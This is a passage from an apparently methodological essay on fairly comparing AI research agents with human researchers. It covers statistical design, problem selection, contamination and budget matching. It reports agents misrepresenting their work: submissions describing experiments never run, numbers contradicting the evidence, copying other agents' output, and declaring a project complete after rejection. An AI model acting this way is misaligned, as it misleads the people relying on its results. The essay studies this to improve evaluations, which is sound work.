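| 16 | 3 | 48 | 6 | 0.155 | ±0.33 |
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 6 | 0.161 | ±0.33 |

Doubling the agent runs barely reduces the standard error. Doubling the researchers on the same eight problems helps a little, but even unlimited researchers and runs would leave a standard error of 0.177, the square root of G/8. Putting the additional researchers on new problems helps much more. Assigning the original 24 researchers to 24 different problems gives nearly as small a standard error as having 48 researchers on 16 problems. This gain doesn't depend on the extra agent runs, because the standard error is still 0.165 with only two runs per problem, which keeps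 the total at the original 48.

The number of problems the researchers are spread across can decide whether the study succeeds. Suppose agents are exactly as good as researchers and the non-inferiority margin is half a grade. A study of eight problems with three researchers each has only about a 50% chance of demonstrating non-inferiority. If the same 24 researchers are spread across 24 problems, the chance is about 84%.

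In this model, spreading a fixed number of researchers over more problems never increases the standard error. It helps a lot when G is large and makes no difference when G and E are both zero. In Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, the choice of tasks contributes most of the uncertainty. Someone has to write and test each new problem, though, so investigators have to weigh the cost of that work against the cost of researchers' time.

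With one researcher per problem, the investigators also can't tell how much of the spread in the 24 observed gaps is G and how much is H, though the spread still gives them a valid standard error. If the agent wins by two grades on some problem, the problem may suit agents, or its researcher may have had a bad week. The investigators therefore can't say which kinds of problem agents are better at, and they have no separate estimates of G and H for planning the next study.

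A compromise is to use 18 problems, with two researchers on each of six and one on each of the other twelve. This also takes 24 researchers. The standard error is 0.177, and the six pairs give a rough estimate of H.

### The hierarchical bootstrap

The formula works for averages. For a median or for TasteVal's compute multiplier, investigators can use a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates the sampling by computer:

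1. Draw K problems at random from the K in the study, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each problem drawn, draw m of its human attempts and n of its agent runs, also with replacement.
3. Recompute the gap.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The estimated standard error depends on which levels the investigator resamples. In the example with eight problems, the true standard error is 0.219. Resampling only the attempts and runs within each problem gives about 0.108, because the set of problems stays fixed. Resampling whole problems and keeping their attempts and runs unchanged gives about 0.205. Resampling at every level gives about 0.232, which is slightly too large because the differences between problems already include some of the chance variation from the people and runs assigned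 to them.

Resampling whole problems captures variation among humans only if different people worked on each problem. The test of CheXNet, a chest X-ray network, did not capture this variation because the same four radiologists read every image. In TasteVal, holding the human results fixed matters much less if no expert attempted more than one task, because resampling the tasks then also resamples the experts. In that case, the larger concern is that eight tasks are few for any bootstrap.

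### Crossed, split-plot and nested designs

In a crossed design, every reader reads every case. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy* (Novak, Hollowday and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan for such a study of fracture detection. Eighteen clinicians from six professions were to read 500 X-rays without AI and again with it a month later, for 18,000 readings in total.

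In a split-plot design, investigators divide the readers and cases into groups, and each reader reads every case in their own group and no others. Twilt and colleagues used this design in their prostate study.

In a nested design, each case is read by only one reader, or each researcher works on only one problem. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* divided 480 prostate scans among 16 readers, who read 30 each, once with AI and once without. When readers have different cases, some of the differences between their results come from the cases. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer suggest treating each reader as a small separate study and combining the results with a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows for this.

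A crossed design works well for comparing people with and without AI, because each person works in both arms and differences in skill cancel out. When agents work alone, people appear only in the human arm, so these differences remain, and reusing a few people on many problems makes the result depend on who those people are.

In the example above, suppose that 0.16 of the human variance of 0.36 comes from lasting differences in skill and the other 0.20 from luck and from how well a person suits the problem. All three designs below have eight problems, 24 human attempts and six agent runs per problem.

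| Design | Researchers | Problems per researcher | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 24 | 1 | 0.219 |
| Split-plot, in four groups | 12 | 2 | 0.234 |
| Crossed | 3 | 8 | 0.308 |

The skill term is 0.16 divided by the number of researchers, so it is eight times larger with three people than with 24. The split-plot design loses little precision and needs half as many people, which is useful when qualified researchers are hard to find. Because each person attempts two problems, the design also gives some information about lasting skill.

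### Washout periods and Latin squares

A washout period is the gap of a month or so between two readings of the same case. Researchers won't forget what solved a problem in that time, and a longer break would cause other difficulties because new papers and models would appear.

When each researcher attempts the same problem both alone and with the agent, having half of them start alone and half start with the agent cancels the effect of practice only if both conditions teach them equally much. Suppose that a first attempt scores 50 without the agent and 60 with it, so the true benefit is 10 points. A second attempt scores 15 points higher if the first was made alone, but 20 points higher if the first was made with the agent, because the researcher has also seen the agent's ideas. The unaided attempts then average 60 (50 in one half and 70 in the other), and the aided attempts average 67.5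 (75 and 60). The estimated benefit would be 7.5 points instead of 10.

The alternative, giving each person different problems under each condition, can be organised as a Latin square, a grid in which every condition appears exactly once in each row and each column. With three conditions, it could look like this:

| | Problem set A | Problem set B | Problem set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | alone | with a chatbot | with a research agent |
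| Group 2 | with a research agent | alone | with a chatbot |
| Group 3 | with a chatbot | with a research agent | alone |

Each group works under all three conditions, and each problem set appears under all three, but nobody sees a problem twice. A more skilled group or a harder problem set therefore affects all three conditions equally. The Latin square doesn't cancel the effect of a particular match between a group and a problem set. If group 1 knows a lot about set A and works on it in the "alone" condition, that condition will look better than it should. Random assignment makes such matches a matter of chance, and using several squares averages them out.

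*Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a design of this type to test ClinGeX, an agent that helps specialists interpret genetic findings. They recruited 45 participants and prepared 135 cases, divided equally among three tasks: classifying genetic variants, explaining rare diseases and choosing the next step for cancer patients. Participants worked without AI, with the general-purpose chatbot DeepSeek, or with ClinGeX.

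Each participant handled nine cases over two weeks, three under each condition. Three different people assessed each case, one under each condition. This design required 135 assessments per task. If all 15 participants had assessed all 45 cases under all three conditions, each task would have required 2,025 assessments, and everyone would have seen each case three times. Expert panels judged whether each conclusion was substantially correct.

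| Share of conclusions judged correct | Without AI | With DeepSeek | With ClinGeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant classification | 22.2% | 15.6% | 51.1% |
| Rare disease | 28.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% |
| Cancer decisions | 31.1% | 20.0% | 64.4% |

Zheng and colleagues analysed the answers using a regression with condition as a fixed effect and participant and case as random effects. ClinGeX raised the estimated share of correct conclusions by 29.9, 29.6 and 33.4 percentage points compared with working without AI, and all three improvements were statistically significant.

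The regression allows for differences in participants' skill and cases' difficulty, but it assumes that ClinGeX improves the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for every participant and every case. In terms of the variance formula, it leaves out G. If ClinGeX helps much more with some cases than with others, the reported p-values understate the uncertainty. The data could hardly show whether it does, since each case had only one assessment per condition. Gains of about 30 points on three tasks are still good evidence that ClinGeX helped these participants. It is less certain how far the result extends to other specialists, because each task had only 15 participants, recruited through a single centre.

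Agents that work alone need no Latin square, because they can attempt every problem afresh under every condition.

### Why repeated runs are not a sample of researchers

Twenty-four runs of one agent share the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), instructions and tools, so they aren't equivalent to 24 researchers. If the model makes the same error on a problem in every run, averaging the runs won't remove it. In the variance formula, such an error is part of G, and E contains only what changes from one run to the next. Testing more problems would show whether such errors are common, but only for that model and setup.

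A claim about AI agents in general would require testing several models and adding another term, M/L, where M is the variance of the average gap among models and L is the number of models tested. With M = 0.04 and one model, the standard error in the eight-problem example would rise from 0.219 to 0.297, and adding problems or runs could not bring it below 0.2. There are only a few leading models and they aren't a random sample, so it usually makes more sense to treat the model as a fixed effect and limit the claim to that model, with its instructions and tools.

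In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) show how much the choice of model can matter. They gave 150 agents, built on two Claude models, ten years of trading data for a US stock fund and six questions similar to those in an earlier study of 164 human teams. Every agent fitted a linear trend, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of the human teams had chosen. This may be partly because the agents were asked for an average change per year.

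One question was whether trading volume had risen. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Sixty of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, compared with 34 of the 35 OpenAI Codex agents that Gao and Xiao ran on the same task. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points among the Claude agents but only 1.7 among the Codex agents. Someone who had tested only Codex could have mistaken the agents' close agreement for certainty about the answer.

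Runs must also be independent of one another for E/n to be correct. In trial runs where Gao and Xiao had not isolated the agents, some found and copied other agents' output.

Runs of one model can still vary as much as people do. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had Claude Code and Codex each analyse the same immigration data 20 times and compared the results with the work of 20 human teams. They scored the similarity of any two analyses from 0 (no methodological choices in common) to 1 (identical choices). The median similarity was about 0.45 within both the human and Claude Code groups, but 0.70 among the Codex analyses. The median similarity between the Claude Code analyses and the human ones was only 0.38, so the Claude Code runs can't be treated as a sample of human researchers, even though they were similarly diverse.

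The spread of results also depends on the instructions. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select results that fitted the hypothesis, the number of runs in which Claude Code reported support for it rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, although the estimates barely changed. Bertran and colleagues made about 5,000 runs with four models and five personas, ranging from sceptical to openly eager for confirmation. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two extremes, depending on the dataset.

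The evidence on milder prompts is mixed. Alizadeh and colleagues found that telling an agent it held anti-immigration views did not shift its average estimates. But in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), which also uses immigration data, agents with assigned beliefs reproduced 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing ideologies. Investigators therefore can't assume that a prompt change is harmless, and should choose the prompt before the study, keep it unchanged, and publish it.

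Testing several models helps less than their number suggests if they make the same mistakes. In *Taxi* (2026), four agents judged 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws in software. All four were wrong about 574 of them, whereas about 120 would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of the shared errors came from a single code repository, where the answer key may have been wrong. Without that repository, the figures were 309 and about 65. Some warnings are probably hard for everyone, and the study had no human comparison group, so the result doesn't show that agents share more errors than people do.

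Shared origins can make models' errors overlap almost completely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two related models from Meta were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, did so more than 99% of the time. Models from different developers aren't necessarily independent, so investigators who want several independent models have to check how often the models' errors coincide.

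## Choosing the research problems

Adding problems to a study makes the result more precise, but the result still applies only to problems like the ones tested. If agents and people are good at different things, the choice of problems can determine which group performs better.

### How reader studies choose cases

Investigators start with a sampling frame, a list of the cases they could include, such as every woman screened at certain hospitals in one year. They then take consecutive eligible cases from it, so that they can't pick the ones they expect to go well. FDA accepts this method.

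Cancer is so rare in screening that a representative sample would consist almost entirely of healthy women. Reader studies therefore often use enrichment, which means including a higher proportion of diseased cases than occurs in practice. Investigators can also add unusually difficult cases, which the FDA calls a stress test. Both methods allow a smaller study but can change how readers behave.

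Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured such a change. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. Even so, only about 1% of the radiologists' cases showed cancer. They missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed only 12%. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, but this difference could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence (the share of cases with the disease). Still, radiologists would produce this pattern if they expected more disease and therefore called more cases positive.

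In *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, Gallas, Chen and colleagues varied the mix of cases across five laboratory reader studies of digital and film mammograms, with 20 radiologists in each. As prevalence rose from 10.6% to 45.6%, sensitivity on digital images rose from 68% to 75% and specificity fell from 61% to 53%, while the area under the ROC curve changed by at most 0.02. The radiologists had only become more willing to call a case positive. Harder cases, however, did reduce the area under the curve, which fell from 0.70–0.74 to 0.63–0.68 when nearly all the healthy cases were ones that had looked suspicious in an earlier trial.

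The sampling frame could be a list of every project that a laboratory's staff started in the past year, including abandoned ones. A list of published papers is a worse frame because nearly every project on it worked. Comparing the study's problems with the full list shows whether a whole type of project is missing (spectrum bias). A stress test would add problems on which good researchers usually fail.

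Prevalence corresponds to the share of problems that have a solution within reach or, in an audit, the share of AI models that have the flaw in question. Suppose an auditor flags 88% of flawed models and 27% of sound ones, the same rates as the radiologists in the laboratory. If half the models in the study are flawed, 77% of the flagged models have the flaw. If 1% are flawed, as might happen in practice, only 3% do. Researchers can still use an enriched study to compare how well agents and people tell flawed models from sound ones, but not to estimate how often their flags will be right in practice.

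### When the mix decides the winner

In the studies by Gallas and colleagues, the mix changed the scores, but film scored slightly higher than digital with all five mixes, though none of the differences passed their threshold for significance. The order is more likely to change when a machine is compared with people, because the two can fail on different cases. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 breast cancers on which a commercial AI system and radiologists had disagreed. The 15 that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for the 11 that radiologists missed. The sample is small, but it suggests that this system would look worse against radiologists in a study with many small tumours than in one with many large tumours.

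Suppose that agents score 0.9 and humans 0.6 on research problems with a clear metric, while on open-ended problems agents score 0.2 and humans 0.5. If p is the share of problems with a clear metric, the overall gap between agents and humans is

0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) = 0.6p − 0.3.

The gap is zero when p is one half.

| Share of problems with a clear metric | Agents' mean | Humans' mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
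| 25% | 0.375 | 0.525 | −0.15 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.725 | 0.575 | +0.15 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 0.59 | +0.24 |

The agent and the human researchers have the same abilities in every row. Two laboratories could run flawless studies of the same agent and reach opposite conclusions because one chose mostly problems with a clear metric and the other chose mostly open-ended ones.

Investigators should divide the problems into groups, called strata, and report the gap for each one. If they also want an overall figure, they should fix the weights before they see any results. The weights can come from the sampling frame. For example, if 30% of a laboratory's projects have a clear metric, and the gap is 0.3 on those projects and −0.3 on the rest, the overall gap is 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.12.

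The number of problems in each stratum doesn't have to match the weights. Suppose each stratum has 12 problems, and the observed gap has a standard deviation of 0.3 across them. If the observed averages equal the true ones, the results are as follows.

| | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clear metric | +0.30 | 0.11 to 0.49 |
| Open-ended | −0.30 | −0.49 to −0.11 |
| Weighted overall | −0.12 | −0.26 to 0.02 |

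If the investigators reported only the overall figure, they would call the comparison inconclusive, although the study had found a clear advantage for each side. If they had instead used 20 problems with a clear metric and only four open-ended ones, the standard error of the overall gap would have been 0.107 instead of 0.066, because open-ended problems have most of the weight in this example.

The FDA likewise asks for results by subgroup, such as by lesion type and size. It expects a subgroup to be large enough for a statistically significant result only if the company makes a claim about that subgroup.

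### Contamination

A problem is contaminated if the agent can look up or remember the answer instead of working it out. The answer may be online or in the model's training data, or the developer may have trained the model on that very problem. Contamination can noticeably raise an agent's mean score even if it affects only a few problems. For example, an agent might average 0.50 on a set of 20 problems if it had seen none of the answers. If it has seen the answers to four of them and scores 0.95 on each of those, its mean rises to 0.59.

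*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tried to prevent this by using tasks from papers presented at AI conferences in 2025. It gave agents each paper's data, evaluation code and earlier methods, but withheld the paper's new method. It also restricted web searches to material from before late October 2024 and blocked 160 web addresses related to the papers. An agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, beat the best earlier method in only 1 of 15 runs.

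Blocking web addresses doesn't remove anything from a model's memory, so the tasks lose their value for models trained after the papers appeared. Blocking can also keep the agent from material that a researcher would normally read. People can remember answers too, and a specialist who joins a human arm in late 2026 may well have read the withheld methods in 2025.

Knowing the answer doesn't always help an agent. When Garikaparthi and colleagues told the GPT-5 agent the main idea of the withheld method, it implemented the idea on two tasks but still scored below the earlier methods on both. A more capable agent would probably gain more from such a hint, so contamination can exaggerate the progress from one model to the next.

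Unpublished questions are a stronger remedy. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists for follow-ups to their own papers that, as far as they knew, nobody had published, so agents could use the internet freely. But scientists must be willing to give away their ideas, and ten scientists supplied only 15 questions. Graders also have no known answer to compare a submission with. Publishing the questions removes their protection, and Lee and colleagues have released their benchmark along with the agents' working records.

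Investigators can also build new tasks, as Jaffe and Sherburn did for TasteVal. This lets investigators control the difficulty and make sure that each task runs and that its score is meaningful. But building and testing tasks takes skilled people's time, and a task designed to work tends to be tidier than a problem that came up in research. A new task may also be a known problem in a new setting, in which case an agent that remembers the solution still has an advantage.

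The last option is to take an active line of research and start from a point after the model's training data ends. This preserves a real problem with a real history, but few problems qualify, and each newer model needs a later starting point. A comparison of several models has to start after the most recent model's training data ends. By then, other agents may already have found the improvements that agents find easily.

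Investigators will be tempted to reuse good problems. The FDA advises companies against reusing test cases, but for those that do, it recommends a small fixed limit on how often each case is used, a log of every access, and a barrier that keeps developers from seeing results on individual cases. It also asks for separate results on the reused and new cases. Reporting agents' scores this way would be useful too, since a much better score on the reused problems would suggest contamination.

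### Two sets of selection criteria

In July 2026, METR published eight criteria for choosing an optimisation problem and the agent's starting state. Lee and colleagues published their criteria that October in *Into the Unknown*. Each problem began with a paper whose first or last author would help build the benchmark. The paper needed experiments that can run entirely on a computer and, if it was from 2024 or earlier, a good citation record. The author then proposed a follow-up that would merit publication if done well. The table lists METR's criteria in order with the nearest equivalent in *Into the Unknown*.

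| METR | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The problem resembles research at leading AI companies | The paper is relevant to research at US national laboratories |
| The outcome metric is well defined | The scientist lists conditions for success; about half the problems have no single metric |
| Past progress has been regular | No equivalent |
| Data exist on what human effort achieves | No equivalent, since nobody is known to have done the work |
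| Progress is cheap to verify | An AI judge checks the paper, code and logs against the conditions |
| Earlier agents have not already optimised the starting state | No explicit rule |
| The agent doesn't know of later progress | The follow-up has no known published counterpart |
| The developer hasn't trained the agent on the problem | No explicit rule, but an unpublished question makes this unlikely |

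METR considers the first criterion the most important. It warns that the other seven narrow the scope to make measurement practical, which could overstate how useful agents are. The sixth and seventh also conflict. A recent starting state may contain other agents' work, while an older one may predate progress described in the model's training data. METR believes that the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, meets most of the criteria. It can't be sure about the eighth, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they train on the contest.

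Requiring problems to allow regular progress makes it possible to estimate how much progress another thousand dollars of work will bring. It also excludes problems that stall for months until somebody has a new idea, so the comparison can't show whether AI agents or human researchers are better at those.

*Into the Unknown* covers quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and related fields. In some of its problems, the agent has to find a better method, such as one that reconstructs a function from fewer measurements. In the exploratory problems, it has to decide which experiment would answer a question, such as how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless.

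Lee and colleagues gave each agent the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions. They set no time limit and relaunched an agent up to five times if its work was unfinished. A submission consisted of a paper, code and logs. It counted as valid only if it met every condition for integrity, completeness and the scientist's standard for success.

Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems. None of the 135 submissions was valid, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 submissions, the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper described work the agent had not done.

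| Agent | Submissions that passed the integrity check, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 |
| Each of the other six | 0 |

The result of zero is partly due to the all-or-nothing rule. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the conditions for completeness and success, and four of its submissions met at least 90% of the conditions for success. Across all agents, 128 submissions had inadequate files or records, such as a missing timestamped plan. GPT-6 Astra also judged the submissions, including its own, so its lead may be partly due to self-preference.

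No human researchers attempted the 15 problems, so the benchmark can't show whether agents do worse than people. Human researchers might also fail a rule that requires every record to be in order. Reporting experiments that never took place is a serious fault whatever the human success rate, but a comparison would still need to measure how often people's papers fail the same check.

### Choosing problems after pilot runs

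Investigators often test candidate problems on an agent and drop the ones that seem too easy or too hard. The FDA advises against the medical equivalent, enriching a study with cases chosen by how the device performed on them.

Selecting problems by the agent's results on them can bias the comparison. Suppose agents solve half the candidate problems with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, while people solve every problem with probability 0.5, so the two sides are equally good on average. To make the test challenging, the investigators run the agent once on each problem and keep only those it fails. About 80% of these come from the half on which the agent is weak, so its expected success rate in the main study is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, compared with 0.5 for people. If the investigators had kept only the problems the agent solved, perhaps because the setup seemed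 to work on those, its expected rate would have been 0.68.

Running the agent again doesn't correct this bias, because the selection has changed which problems are in the study. The same bias arises if investigators select problems by human results. A list of problems that mathematicians have failed to solve is an extreme case.

Pilot runs are still useful for finding broken code, unclear instructions and unrealistic time limits. Investigators can fix or drop a problem for these reasons without looking at who did well on it. If they also need to remove problems that everyone or no one solves, they can set a rule in advance, apply it to pilot attempts by both people and agents, and limit their conclusion to problems of medium difficulty. They should publish the list of dropped problems with the reason for each. Investigators should tune the agent on separate problems, as Garikaparthi and colleagues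 did by setting aside three development tasks.

### Choosing problems that are easy to grade

*ResearchGym* shows how many papers a requirement for objective grading can exclude. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 prominent conference papers. An automated filter removed theory, survey and analysis papers, and any that lacked public code or data or needed too much computing power. The researchers chose five of the remaining 90 by hand, partly because a program could score the results. Each step was reasonable, but the five tasks come from 0.4% of the original papers and don't represent the rest.

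In alignment research, the same filter would keep projects such as making a model more resistant to adversarial prompts, or training a monitor to recognise bad behaviour in labelled examples. It would remove much of the work that comes before a metric exists, such as deciding what counts as deception by a model or which dangers deserve study. It would also remove projects that end in a judgment, such as whether mixed evidence is enough to call a model safe. Almost by definition, it would exclude tasks that people find hard to supervise.

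Choosing only problems with an existing metric probably favours agents, which can make many attempts to improve a score at little cost. In TasteVal, models' results fell when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the metric, though on too few tasks to be conclusive. METR also notes that many parts of AI research aren't a matter of maximising an existing metric. A study restricted to problems with a metric can still support a claim about such problems.

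Investigators can classify every project in the sampling frame before any filtering and report the share they could not grade, which shows how much the restriction to gradable projects matters. Suppose they can grade 30% of a laboratory's projects, and agents lead by 0.3 on those. That lead adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the overall gap, so agents are ahead overall only if they trail by less than 0.09/0.7, or about 0.13, on the untested 70%.

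## Equal time, money, compute and feedback

After choosing the problems, investigators have to decide how much time, money and computing each side may use. People and agents use these resources in very different proportions, so budgets that are equal in one are usually unequal in the others.

### What investigators can match

| Resource | Why an equal amount may not be equal in practice |
|---|---|
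| Calendar time | People sleep and have other duties. Agents run day and night, and several can run at once. |
| Working hours | An agent's hour costs far less than a researcher's. Experiments also run while nobody is working. |
| Experiment compute | A fast side uses up its allowance, and a slow side may never reach it. |
| Total cost | The result depends on wages, on prices for model access, and on whether chips count. |
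| Scored submissions | Each score tells a contestant what to try next. |
| Access to literature | A recent paper or a rival's code may contain most of the answer. |
| Preparation | A person may need days to learn a field. The agent's developer has already paid for its training. |
| Tools | Most researchers now work with AI assistants, so a ban makes the human arm less realistic. |

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid human researchers $150 an hour, while each agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage fees. Suppose a researcher runs an experiment every two hours and an agent runs five in eight hours, which is roughly the pace in their study. If we leave out the cost of chips, we can match an agent to one researcher's working day on time (eight hours), experiments (four) or money ($1,200).

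| Matched on | Agent's hours | Agent's experiments | Agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 8 | 5 | $32 |
| Cost | 300 | 188 | $1,200 |
| Experiments | 6.4 | 4 | $26 |

What to hold equal depends on the question. A laboratory choosing between hiring researchers and running agents needs to compare them at equal total cost, including the cost of experiments. METR considers this the most informative basis. An investigator who wants to know whether agents learn as much from an experiment as researchers do needs to give both the same number of experiments and the same feedback.

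Researchers' attention may also be the scarce resource. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up a training script with an AI model's help. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A limit on active human time doesn't by itself limit how long the model works or how much it spends while its user is away.

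### Equal limits and unequal use

Two sides with the same limit may use very different amounts of it. In the conference-paper study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents could check their remaining tokens, compute and time at any moment, yet both left more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

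Investigators can force an agent to continue, but this changes the comparison too. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on replicating 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and scored them against detailed checklists. Most models stopped early, so Starace and colleagues also tested a version of the agent that couldn't end its run before the time limit and had new instructions to work step by step. OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. This reversed the ranking of the two models, even though both setups allowed 12 hours.

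The announced budget also matters. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes runs of one agent with instructions that were almost identical except for the time limit. At the same elapsed time, the agent's performance differed considerably depending on the total time it expected to have. People also plan differently for a day than for a week. An investigator therefore can't assume that a contestant's progress eight hours into a 48-hour attempt shows what the same contestant would do with an eight-hour limit. METR recommends telling both sides their budget and how their work will be scored.

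The study plan should specify what happens when a contestant stops early, and the results should include the time, money, compute and feedback each side actually used. If investigators prompt agents to continue, they should count those prompts as human help and offer the human researchers the same encouragement.

### Why one budget can produce either winner

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared agents with 61 human experts on seven machine-learning engineering tasks. The experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. The agents were ahead when both sides had a short time budget but behind when both had a long one. The models are long out of date, but the experiment shows that a result at a single budget can mislead, because the choice of budget can determine which side looks better.

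PaperBench found the same pattern. Starace and colleagues recruited eight machine learning PhD students and graduates, collected three attempts to replicate each of four papers, and compared them with a 36-hour run of o1. The agent wrote a lot of code in the first hour and then hardly improved, while people started slowly and overtook it after 24 hours. On the three papers with 48 hours of human work, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%.

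The hours in that comparison are hard to interpret. The participants worked part-time over four weeks, and their recorded hours included time when their computers ran experiments unattended, which makes people look slower. Other choices favoured the participants, who worked on the papers they felt most confident about and could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. After the first week, only the best of the three people on each paper continued, whereas the agent's score was an average over runs. The 48-hour figure therefore leaves out the hours of the other two people.

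If investigators record scores throughout an attempt, they can plot each side's progress against time or money and report the whole curve. Contestants plan for the full budget, though, so a score partway through may not show what they would have achieved with a smaller budget. Testing a few separate budgets, such as one day and one week, avoids this problem but requires more attempts.

### The expenditure horizon

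In July 2026, METR proposed summarising two such curves in one number, the agent's expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which people and the agent make the same progress, so their curves cross. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. If s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars and s_H(x) is the human score for the same spending, the horizon is the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x).

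Suppose people speed up a program by 1% for every $2,500 of work, and an agent speeds it up by 1.5x/(x + 500) percent after x dollars of work. The agent makes quick progress at first but never gains more than 1.5%.

| Budget | Agent's gain | People's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.75% | 0.20% |
| $1,000 | 1.00% | 0.40% |
| $3,250 | 1.30% | 1.30% |
| $10,000 | 1.43% | 4.00% |

The horizon in this example is $3,250, but a laboratory should switch from the agent to people before spending that much, because the last dollars spent on the agent achieve very little. It should switch when another dollar buys the same gain from either, which happens after about $870. By then the agent has gained 0.95%. People would have charged about $2,380 for that gain, so the laboratory saves about $1,510, which METR calls the cost saving. The calculation assumes that the agent's work doesn't make the remaining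 improvements harder for people to find.

The horizon exists only if the agent's returns diminish faster than people's. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that this was broadly true in April 2026, because agents could either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement soon runs out of them, and a second run mostly finds the same ones. Once agents are ahead at every budget, the curves no longer cross, and investigators have to use another measure, such as how much each side spends to reach a given score. When the two curves have similar slopes, a small error in either moves the horizon a long way.

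### The NanoGPT illustration

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It first estimated how much progress costs when people do the work. Two prolific contributors said that six of their improvements, totaling 9.8%, had taken 142 hours, or about 14 hours per 1%. An AI model that judged the contest's code changes estimated 10 hours per 1%. METR raised this to 16 because the model's estimates for those six improvements were lower than the contributors' own. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

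METR then ran six models, each starting from the contest's March 2026 record, and spent up to $10,000 per run over five days. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that only look faster. When an agent reported progress, METR therefore re-ran its solution at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the re-runs, so both had a horizon of zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

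The two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, achieved real gains of about 1.5% and 1%, respectively. The contest's maintainer judged that the changes behind roughly 60% and 50% of those gains would be good enough to adopt. The horizons still count the full gains, including those from changes that didn't meet that standard.

The result depends heavily on the price of human progress, as METR's own recalculation shows.

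| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $2,500 estimate of human cost is probably too low. One of the contributors also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over 18 records, that is about 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours the two contributors reported per record. The estimate and the interviews also leave out people who tried but never set a record. A higher human cost would lengthen the agents' horizons.

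METR also included chips in the agents' cost but not in the human cost. This matters less, because the two contributors each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. The agents had continuous access to 32 high-end chips, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR believes a more economical setup would make the agents cheaper without much increasing the gain they eventually reach.

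### Later models on the speedrun

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. The test also did not include anything released since. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

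Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports results for the three missing models on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The agents started from a method that needs 3,290 steps, had no internet access, and tried to approach the human record of 2,600. Fable 5's best run closed 81.7% of that gap, compared with 53.6% for Opus 5, 39.4% for Opus 4.8, 35.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.1% for GPT-5.5. These are best cases, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising after 24 hours.

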